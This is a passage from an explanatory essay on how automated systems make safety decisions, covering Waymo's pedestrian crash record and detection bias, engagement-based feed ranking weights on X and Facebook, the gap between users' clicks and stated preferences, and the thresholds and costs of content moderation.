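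If the model is right, the software reacted better than a careful driver would have. But the model starts at the speed the Waymo was already doing, so it tests only the reaction. A careful driver might have been going more slowly, because it was drop-off time and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the Waymo would have stopped before reaching the child if it had started braking at the same point, and equally hard, from a slightly lower speed of just under 16 mph. A human driver who took a second to respond and then braked at 7 metres per second squared could have stopped in time from 13 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the Waymo had been cautious enough, given the school and the children nearby. That is the right question, and answering it takes more than a model of reaction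 times. A fairer benchmark would also model how fast careful people drive past a school at drop-off time.

### Whether cars detect everyone equally well

Reacting quickly only helps if the car has detected the person. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern tested standard image-recognition systems on photographs of American streets. The systems were about five percentage points less accurate at detecting pedestrians with darker skin.

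In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li and colleagues later tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Some difference is to be expected, because children are smaller and take up fewer pixels. An early version of the study, from 2023, also reported a gap of about 7.5 points between people with light and dark skin, but the final version found the clearest problem with age.

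Both studies tested research software on single camera images. A driverless car's cameras capture most pedestrians in many images in a row, so the software can miss a person in one image without causing harm, although a child who runs out from behind an SUV may be visible in only a few. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, which are much less affected by poor light than cameras are and don't rely on the contrast between a person's skin and the background. These sensors should narrow the gap in detection between people with lighter and darker skin, but a child is a small target for them too.

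Waymo's published crash figures don't divide pedestrians by age or skin tone, so they can't show whether the gap has closed, but they do limit how bad the effect could be. Waymo's cars had seven pedestrian injury crashes, compared with 93 expected with human drivers. If a fifth of those 93 would have injured people with darker skin, the expected number for this group would be about 19. Even if all seven of Waymo's crashes injured people from this group, that would be over 60 per cent fewer than expected. If children would have been injured in a tenth of the 93, the same worst case would be about 25 per cent fewer. For a much smaller group, such as wheelchair users, the total can't rule out an increase, because even seven crashes could be more than expected.

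Waymo's cars probably haven't made the roads more dangerous for children or darker-skinned people as a whole, but one group may be benefiting less than another. The British draft forbids a disproportionate increase in risk, and it is unclear whether an unequal reduction would count. Crash records will take years to reveal such a difference. Regulators could find it much sooner by requiring companies to report the distance at which their full set of sensors detects children and adults of different skin tones, by day and at night.

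### Launching early or waiting

In another RAND report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves asked whether to allow driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver, or to wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They simulated many possible futures for American roads. Allowing the cars early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. The early cars save some lives during the years that would otherwise be spent waiting, and their use on the road helps to improve them.

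The main risk of launching driverless cars early is that crashes turn the public or regulators against them. Suppose that American roads have 40,000 deaths a year and driverless cars do a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers would then save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 75 per cent safer would save 3,000. If the better cars are ten years away, launching early saves 4,000 lives in the meantime. But each year that a backlash delays the better cars means 2,600 more deaths, so a delay of more than about 18 months would cancel the benefit.

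In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept expanding in the same city, so although the backlash ended Cruise's service, it doesn't seem to have delayed the technology by much.

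A threshold of 10 per cent is also nearly impossible to verify. Distinguishing a car that is 10 per cent safer from one that is no safer would take more than 20 billion miles of driving if deaths were the only measure. A regulator who used that threshold could easily approve a car that was less safe than the human drivers it replaced. Pedestrians and cyclists would bear much of the risk without having agreed to it.

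The argument is largely settled for Waymo in the cities where it has a record, because its reduction in injury crashes already exceeds the 75 per cent that Kalra and Groves treated as a strict requirement. The choice between a full launch and years of waiting now matters most for newer companies, but a regulator could offer them a middle course. It could let a company with a sound safety case start with a few dozen cars, and allow more once those cars have driven the first few million miles with fewer injuries than human drivers would have caused.

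## How a feed turns predictions into a ranking

A post's place in a feed depends on a score, calculated by multiplying the predicted probability of each reaction by its weight and adding the results. Reactions the company wants to avoid, such as a user reporting the post, have negative weights. X's model makes about sixty of these predictions for every post, according to JOPR.

As JOPR explains, X's formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this particular user will react to the post in that way, not by the number of reactions the post already has. The published weights include 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. People often misread such weights as applying to past reactions, and a claim circulated that one report cancels out 468 likes. But the chance that a user will report a post is usually tiny. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report takes 0.234 off the score, about as much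 as a 47 per cent chance of a like adds.

A rare reaction needs a large weight to affect the ranking. So part of each weight corrects for rarity, and the rest is a judgement about how much the reaction matters. The published number doesn't separate the two.

### Facebook's points and Twitter's weights

In 2018 Facebook began to rank its feed for what it called meaningful social interactions. It said it wanted people to talk to their friends more and scroll passively less. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as giving more weight to comments, shares and reactions and less to interactions with strangers and small pages. Documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 show that a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and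 a substantial comment 30.

Facebook's own researchers reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2019, its data scientists found that posts drawing the angry-face reaction were especially likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The ranking had at first counted that reaction five times as much as a like, but Facebook reduced its weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to leaked documents, users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were as active as before.

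Twitter published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that no major platform had previously published its engagement formula. Twitter had to release the formula's weights in a separate file, because engineers adjust them so often that they store them outside the code.

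In the first version of that file, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. Twitter soon replaced it with a version that halved this ratio. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. The marketing firm PostEverywhere gives weights of −74 for negative feedback, such as blocking the author or asking to see less, and −369 for a report. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four.

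### A friend's news and a provocation

An example with invented probabilities shows what the 2023 weights could do. A friend of the user posts that she has a new job, and the system predicts a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply. Someone else posts an insult aimed at people who vote as the user does. The system predicts a 3 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply. The scores are

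friend's news: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.12

provocation: 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.42.

The provocative post ranks far higher, although the user is more than three times as likely to like the friend's news. Nearly all of the provocative post's score comes from the chance of a reply, and the formula gives angry and kind replies the same weight.

Negative feedback can correct this, but only if the system predicts a high enough chance of it. A 0.3 per cent chance takes 0.22 off the provocation's score, leaving it at 0.20, still above the friend's news. A 0.5 per cent chance brings it down to 0.05, below the friend's news. The order changes at about 0.41 per cent, so a model that predicts 0.3 per cent when the true chance is 0.5 per cent will put the two posts in the wrong order. Most people who dislike a post just scroll past it, so the system has few examples from which to learn such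 small differences.

### What X and other platforms disclose

X published new code in January 2026 without the weights. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) didn't think the release would help anyone trying to understand the platform. The August release added the weights and the filters, and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, outsiders can now run the ranking model, and people who post regularly can download a file showing whether X has labelled their account or posts. But nobody outside the company can confirm that its servers use the published numbers.

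Other large platforms disclose less. Engadget called X the only major social network to have open-sourced parts of its recommendation algorithm. Meta has published descriptions of the signals that Facebook and Instagram use, but not their weights. A leaked document reported in 2021 showed that TikTok's system predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

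The table scores the same two posts again with X's August weights. A reply now counts for 5 instead of 13.5, and X multiplies the score of any post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75. X also adds 15 to the reply weight for an original post when the poster and the user follow each other. In the table, the provocation comes from a stranger, and negative feedback is left out.

| Weights | Friend's news | Provocation |
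|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2023 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| X, August 2026, without the bonus | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| X, August 2026, with the bonus | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The bonus puts the friend's post first. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, explained the reason for it in a comment added to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that angry replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts designed to make them angry), and that a "15x boost" for friends' posts had cut it by an order of magnitude. In the published code, the boost is fourfold, from 5 to 20. The effect Bier reported may still be right, but he helped run the product.

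The bonus also favours friends who start arguments. If the friend had posted the insult, with the same 3 per cent chances, it would score 0.62, four times as much as her news about the job.

Another entry in X's list works against the change by adding 0.004 to a post's score for each second of predicted viewing time. If that time is 20 seconds for the stranger's insult and 5 for the friend's news, the insult moves back into first place, by 0.18 to 0.17. X may rescale its time predictions before using them, so the real effect could be smaller. In 2023, Narayanan was glad to see no sign of such a term in Twitter's formula, because people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share.

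X adjusts the scores in several more ways after the sum. When an author appears more than once, the second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third keeps 43.75 per cent. X can also raise one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. The 48-hour age limit applies only to some of the sources from which X collects posts.

### Working backwards from clicks

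A system that learns from behaviour has to infer what people want from what they do. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that designers have concentrated on predicting behaviour and overlooked this step. They imagine a "smart" pantry that watches what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen to match. Such a pantry would order more crisps for an owner who finished every bag, even if that owner would rather not have any in the house. It could predict perfectly what the owner will eat and still order the wrong food, because it can't tell from the empty bags whether the owner loves crisps or just can't resist them.

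Users can write angry replies on impulse or out of habit. More data about a user's angry replies will improve a feed's forecast of her next one, but it won't show whether she is glad she wrote it.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each post takes a minute, which the user could have spent on something worth 1 point to her. After each post, she moves on to the next on impulse with probability *p*, and otherwise she stops to think. On average, she sees 1/(1 − *p*) posts before she stops to think.

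| Version of the feed | Value of each post | *p* | Posts per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | +1.0 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 5 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | −1.0 |

When the company replaces version A with B, a user's sessions more than double in length and she gets half as much out of them. Version C doubles their length again and leaves her worse off than if she had never opened the app. The next time she stops and thinks, she may delete it. The company would see engagement rise steadily until the day she left. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's full model produces the same pattern, with users suddenly going "cold turkey". Other changes, such as finding better posts, raise engagement and make users happier too, so a rise in engagement alone doesn't show whether users are better off.

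*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* found a similar split among real people when it compared recommendations based on what participants actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind, but they thought the second kind was a better use of their time and were more willing to pay for the service that provided it and to use it again.

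Whether people click on a post also depends on where the system has put it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people copies of a popular Reddit feed with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of a click by about 40 per cent. The move made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought the post was, and participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices. Unless engineers correct for this, a system that learns from clicks will partly learn from its own earlier rankings.

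### What users of Twitter said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's feed gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, weeks before Twitter published its weights, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the person about every tweet.

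The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Question | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
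| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wants to see political tweets like this | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but liked its political choices less than a plain list of the newest political tweets. The algorithm's tweets left people feeling more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness and anger. Milli and colleagues had expected them to leave people happier and less angry, on the theory that a pleasant experience brings users back.

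Comparing the ranked tweets with the newest ones helps separate the algorithm's effect from people's choice to follow angry accounts. Both sets came from each participant's Twitter at the same time, so that choice alone can't explain the difference. The comparison may even understate the algorithm's effect, since the algorithm also helps people find accounts to follow. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats, but the main political results held for people on the left and the right.

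Ranking by what people say they want has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues picked each person's ten favourites from the roughly twenty tweets, anger and hostility fell, but almost entirely because tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side dropped out. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

### Which values X's feed amplifies

In autumn 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal achievement (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). A language model then judged which values each post in their feeds expressed. The researchers used all the posts from accounts each person followed to work out which values made the algorithm more likely to pick a post for the main feed.

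X's algorithm amplified posts about following rules, security and tradition, and held back posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature. To compare this with people's own values, Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. People's values had a correlation of 0.30 with the posts of the accounts they followed, and −0.15 with what the algorithm amplified. The correlation with what the algorithm amplified was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A repeat of the study found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

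These correlations are weak, so many users must have had feeds that suited them. The study is better evidence of a general tilt than of a feed that works against everyone's values.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The values in posts that people liked or reposted matched their own fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the reactions, but under the 2023 weights a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. A Democrat who argues with a post she hates could therefore cause the system to show her more posts like it, which she might then argue with too.

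This explanation is plausible but unproven. The finding about replies rests on roughly 65 replies, out of only 961 reactions with usable labels from 149 people. The researchers didn't test whether replying changes what a person sees, though they recommend testing it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the results when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. In the study, people mostly reacted to posts that fitted their values, and replies were the exception. Most replies also count for less in X's current weights than they did in the 2023 list.

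### Choosing news in a minute and choosing it carefully

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied the same gap in news. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. The participants then saw eight similar posts and got ten coins to spend on the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed. They put more coins on reliable sources, but while scrolling they didn't react to those sources any more than to unreliable ones.

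The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had it. They left out the four who didn't, so all 20 remaining participants had the gap. The test was also easy to meet. A person met it by reacting to a low-quality post after putting one coin or less on that kind of post, and with ten coins for eight posts, the average was only 1.25 coins per post.

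In interviews, Kim and colleagues asked each participant to build a feed from 15 posts for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. These feeds resembled a ranking by engagement even less than random selections of the posts did. Participants put reliable sources near the top and kept a mix of political views, whereas the tweets that Milli and colleagues' participants preferred included much less from the other political side. This may be because Milli and colleagues asked people which tweets they wanted for themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked what somebody else's feed should contain, which probably brings out higher standards.

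### How keen users set the ranking for everyone else

A ranking can also let one person's behaviour affect what other people see. D'Ignazi and colleagues tested this with experiments in 2025. In the first, 432 Americans each saw lists of ten articles, all about the same event but from outlets across the political spectrum. They clicked on one and said whether they would like or share it. People with strong views said they would about half the time, and everyone else 30 to 40 per cent of the time.

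In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed as others clicked. One version counted only clicks and showed everybody the same order. The other gave people on the left, in the centre and on the right separate lists, and counted a click followed by a like or share as 101 clicks. In the second version, people on the left and right clicked on the most extreme articles from their own side about 20 per cent more, and on centrist articles 15 to 20 per cent less. Centrist articles averaged position 2.4 in the shared list, 3.9 in the left's list and 5.5 in the right's.

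The most committed users like and share the most, which pushes their favourites to the top, where more moderate people on the same side click on them. However, D'Ignazi and colleagues used separate lists as well as extra weight on likes and shares, and their simulations suggest that the separate lists did more to pull left and right apart. A weight of 100 is also extreme, and the experiment measured what people read but not whether it changed their opinions.

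### The case for engagement

Companies still have good reasons to use behaviour. Every user produces it constantly at no extra effort, whereas nobody could answer a questionnaire about every post they see. Survey answers are therefore so scarce that a system has trouble predicting them. Economists have also long trusted what people do over what they say, partly because people like to give respectable answers. If a user asks for serious foreign reporting but never opens any, that behaviour gives the system useful information.

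Engagement is also hard to fake at scale. Anyone can lie in a survey, but changing what a model predicts for millions of users takes a large network of accounts that behave like real people. Authors can exploit the system more easily by provoking real people into replying. Those replies are genuine, so a filter for fake accounts won't catch them.

The strongest evidence that engagement ranking benefits users is that they come back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that when companies have compared feeds ranked by engagement with unranked ones, users of the ranked feeds spent more time on the platform and were substantially more likely to still be using it in the long run. Returning month after month is a more considered choice than tapping on a post. Habit can also bring people back, so this doesn't prove that they are better off, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea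 that engagement ranking serves users badly across the board. Milli and colleagues' finding of a slight overall preference for the algorithm's tweets is also evidence against that idea.

None of this justifies a particular set of weights. A newest-first list is a weak baseline, and beating it doesn't show that a reply should count for 13.5 rather than 5. Facebook's staff cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero without losing activity, so a company can sometimes correct a weight with little harm to its business. Participants in a workshop with 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that adding survey answers to the ranking can even improve retention.

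## When to remove or demote a post

Ranking orders the posts in a feed, but some posts break the platform's rules and shouldn't appear at all. Platforms look for these with classifiers, programs that estimate the probability that a post belongs to a category such as hate speech or spam. A classifier only estimates this probability, so people at the platform have to set the threshold above which the system acts.

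### From a probability to a decision

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a post breaks the rules with probability *p*. Let c_wrong be the cost of removing an innocent post, and c_miss the cost of leaving up a post that breaks the rules. Removal then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_wrong, and leaving the post up has an expected cost of *p* × c_miss. Removal is better when

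p × c_miss > (1 − p) × c_wrong,

which rearranges to

p > c_wrong / (c_wrong + c_miss).

The threshold is 20 per cent if a miss counts four times as much as a wrongful removal, and 80 per cent if a wrongful removal counts four times as much as a miss. A platform might reasonably use the first figure for apparent threats against a named person and the second for rude jokes. A better classifier gives more accurate values of *p* but doesn't change the threshold, just as better sensors in a car don't determine how much delay to accept for a cyclist's safety.

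Engineers often avoid deciding how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed violation. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) suggests using human moderators' precision, the share of their removals that are correct, as the minimum for automated decisions. The system then catches as many violations as it can without falling below that minimum. This still implies a ratio between the two errors. A platform that removes a post only when it is at least 90 per cent sure the post breaks the rules is treating a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone there chose that ratio.

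The formula also assumes that when a classifier reports 90 per cent confidence, it is right 90 per cent of the time. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) compared the formula's thresholds with the ones that worked best on real edits. When a false alarm counted 30 times as much as a miss, the formula gave a threshold of about 97 per cent. But at any higher ratio, even the program's most confident predictions weren't reliable enough, so the best threshold in practice was 100 per cent, at which the program would have done nothing.

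### When most of the flagged posts are innocent

Because violations are rare, most of the posts that even a good classifier flags don't break the rules. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 900 posts that break the rules and 9,990 that don't. If the platform removes every flagged post, about eleven of every twelve removals are mistakes.

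If the platform knows only that a post was flagged, the post has about an 8 per cent chance of breaking the rules. That is too low for removal even at a threshold of 20 per cent. Removal would be justified only if leaving up a post that breaks the rules counted more than 11 times as much as removing one that doesn't. For 80 per cent of removals to be correct while catching 900 violations, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent post in 4,400.

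*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found that no threshold allowed a classifier to catch most hateful tweets without also flagging many innocent ones. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29 per cent were hateful under Twitter's own policy. The main cause of the false flags was swearing and abuse that didn't target a protected group, which made up 38 per cent of the highest-scoring tweets. The classifiers also flagged people who were quoting hate, so someone who repeats an insult to complain about it can lose the post.

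The same classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 per cent by score, so a person reading only those would find roughly one hateful tweet for every 22 read. This is why large platforms also use a lower threshold, above which a post goes to a human reviewer. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which three people checked each tweet, starting with the most hateful and popular ones. With the staff that Twitter reported in 2023, this system would have prevented 24.5 per cent of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80 per cent would cost about 1.3 per cent of Twitter's annual revenue for English, and 7.9 per cent for all eight languages.

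Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Their cost estimate covers only wages and assumes that reviewers reach each tweet before it spreads, so the real cost would be higher. But Twitter's record suggests that it made little effort. Five months later, about 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still up, and they were hardly more likely to be gone than harmless ones. Scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to be removed than harmless ones.

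### Demotion

A platform can also leave a post up and show it to fewer people. In the earlier example with X's August weights, a stranger's provocation scored 0.12 and a friend's news 0.08. Halving the provocation's score to 0.06 would rank it below the news. Demotion therefore makes a moderation decision part of the ranking formula. X's weight of −234 for a predicted report similarly lowers a post's score, though nobody has to decide that the post breaks a rule.

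Platforms also demote borderline posts, which come close to breaking a rule but don't. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with posts the closer the posts come to breaking the rules, wherever the company draws the line. A feed ranked by engagement therefore rewards authors for getting as close as they can. Demotion removes that reward, while moving the line would only lead authors to post close to the new one.

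If the aim is to minimise expected harm, demotion makes sense when a platform is unsure whether a post breaks the rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving up a violating post does 4 units of harm. Wrongly removing an innocent post also does 4, of which 1 comes from the lost audience and 3 from the accusation, the mark against the account and the loss of the post itself. Suppose also that demotion cuts a post's audience by 80 per cent. It then leaves 0.8 units of harm if the post breaks the rules, and does 0.8 units of harm to the author if it doesn't. The best policy is therefore to leave the post alone when the probability of a violation is below 20 per cent, demote it between 20 and 80 per cent, and remove it above 80 per cent.

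The case for demotion depends on it being much gentler than removal. If a wrongful removal did no harm beyond the lost audience, the platform should either remove a post or leave it alone, with no middle range for demotion. For a small business or a campaigner, the lost audience may be nearly all of the harm.

Demotion is also harder to notice. An author whose post disappears usually knows it and can appeal, but a demoted post looks like one that nobody found interesting. Even on X, where regular posters can check for labels, few people would think to look. A company that judges its mistakes by the number of complaints will miss nearly all wrongful demotions, and so will demote too much.

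Researchers have the same difficulty. Tonneau and colleagues couldn't observe demotion directly, so they checked whether violent hateful tweets got less early engagement than similar tweets. They didn't, but the sample contained few violent tweets. Experiments that platforms allow provide better evidence. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, which found that filtering affected what people saw but not how they behaved. Reducing exposure may still be worthwhile in itself.

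### After Meta raised its thresholds

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided it was acting on too many posts. It cut back its automatic searches for less serious violations and relied more on user reports. It also replaced its American fact-checkers with notes written by users. According to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, Meta said it would drop most demotions of posts that its systems only predicted might break the rules, and would require greater confidence before making the rest. In terms of the formula, Meta gave more weight to wrongful removals relative to misses.

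Wrongful removals did fall. Meta said that it halved its mistakes in the first quarter, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in the United States at more than 75 per cent. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. That explains some of the fall, since automatic removals dropped from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Halving removals would halve the mistakes even if accuracy stayed the same. A fall of more than 75 per cent suggests that accuracy improved too, although the two sets of figures may not cover the same countries and content.

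Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for the share of removals that were correct, which was more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also says it wrongly removes less than 0.1 per cent of everything people post. As people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, this could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals each quarter.

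It is harder to tell how much more harmful content people now see. For most kinds of violation, Meta reports little change in prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts. But during 2025 it reported rises in bullying and harassment on Facebook, and in nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook as 0.06 to 0.07 per cent at the end of 2024 and 0.09 per cent a few months later. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 0.20 to 0.21 per cent. Meta blamed the latest rise on world events. However, in 2025 it also retrained the reviewers who label the samples, and it has since begun using AI to measure prevalence, so the threefold increase may be partly due to changes in measurement.

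The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, studied nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before Meta's change to 78,000 in the six months after, according to ASIS International. Total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had started recommending political posts again. The last two columns of the table adjust for this increase.

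| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 before | Per 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

A comment was no more likely to be harassment than before, but about 70 per cent more likely to be a threat or hate. That increase is much smaller than the fourfold rise in the headlines, though the total number of threats still matters to the politicians who receive them. CCDH classified the comments with language models that were about 79 per cent accurate. The study had no comparison group, and the change coincided with Donald Trump's return to office, so it can't show how much of the increase Meta caused.

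In The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), Meta answered that the prevalence of hateful conduct didn't increase during 2025. Both claims could be true, since comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of the content on Facebook.

### Errors across languages and dialects

A platform that uses the same threshold for everyone can still make far more mistakes about some people than others. The table shows how well the best conventional classifier for each language picked out hateful tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' data. The score is average precision, which measures what share of flagged tweets are hateful across all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier would score 1. The last column gives the simulated effect of the moderators Twitter reported for each language.

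| Language | Average precision | Engagement with hate prevented |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.31 | a meaningful share |
| Spanish | 0.28 | almost none |
| Portuguese | 0.21 | almost none |
| German | 0.12 | a meaningful share |
| English | 0.11 | a meaningful share |
| Arabic | 0.08 | almost none |
| Indonesian | 0.08 | no staffing figures |
| Turkish | 0.02 | no staffing figures |

Hate was more than twice as common in the Turkish sample as in the English one, so the tendency for scores to be lower where hate is rarer can't explain the Turkish result. The Spanish classifier was better than the English one, but Spanish speakers still got almost no protection because Twitter had too few people to read the posts it flagged.

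*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites AfriHate, a collection of hateful and abusive posts in fifteen African languages, on which the performance of classifiers depended heavily on the language. The AfriHate paper also describes places where platforms fail to moderate real abuse but remove innocent posts that contain a listed word. Posts that mix two languages in a sentence, or write one language in the script of another, are even harder to classify.

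Classifiers can also misjudge dialects within a single language. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. The human labellers had often mistaken ordinary features of the dialect for rudeness, and the classifiers learned the same mistake. A higher removal threshold for posts in that dialect would reduce wrongful removals, but the platform would have to sort its users by how they write. Retraining on labels from people who speak the dialect is slower but avoids sorting users.

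### Language models as moderators

A large language model can read a written policy and apply it to a post, which in principle should help it tell an insult from a quotation. Tonneau and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. It found most of the hateful tweets only by flagging a great many innocent ones, much like the older classifiers. Newer models may do better, but the native speakers who labelled the tweets agreed with one another only moderately, which limits how closely any model can match their judgements.

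Language models do better when the answer is clearer. Meta says that in one test they beat both its existing automated systems and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. It also credits them with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11 per cent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in mid-2026. Over the next few years, Meta plans to move most routine review to such models and keep human reviewers for the hardest cases. That seems sensible, provided Meta keeps enough reviewers.

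Language models may also have the dialect problem. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. These matched human preferences about 4 per cent less accurately for texts in African American Language than in mainstream white English. The study didn't test moderation, but a moderation model trained with such a reward model could have the same bias.

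### Harmless posts in a harmful series

All these methods assess one post at a time. A video of someone crying over a break-up breaks no rule and wouldn't harm most viewers. Forty such videos a day might harm a depressed teenager a lot, but a threshold for single posts would allow them all.

A feed that learns from viewing time can produce such a series without anyone intending it. Suppose a tenth of the videos in a user's feed are sad, and she watches each of them for 32 seconds and each other video for 7. If each day's feed gave every topic its share of her viewing time from the day before, sad videos would make up 34 per cent of the feed on the second day and 70 per cent on the third. The feed would respond the same way whether she was watching because the videos comforted her or because she was too low to scroll on.

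Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi tested this on TikTok in January 2026 with 30 new accounts run by software (*Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, 2026). Each account first searched for phrases expressing distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", or for phrases seeking help, such as "depression help". It then scrolled through 40 videos a day for a week. Some accounts watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer than other videos, some skipped them, and some watched everything for about the same time.

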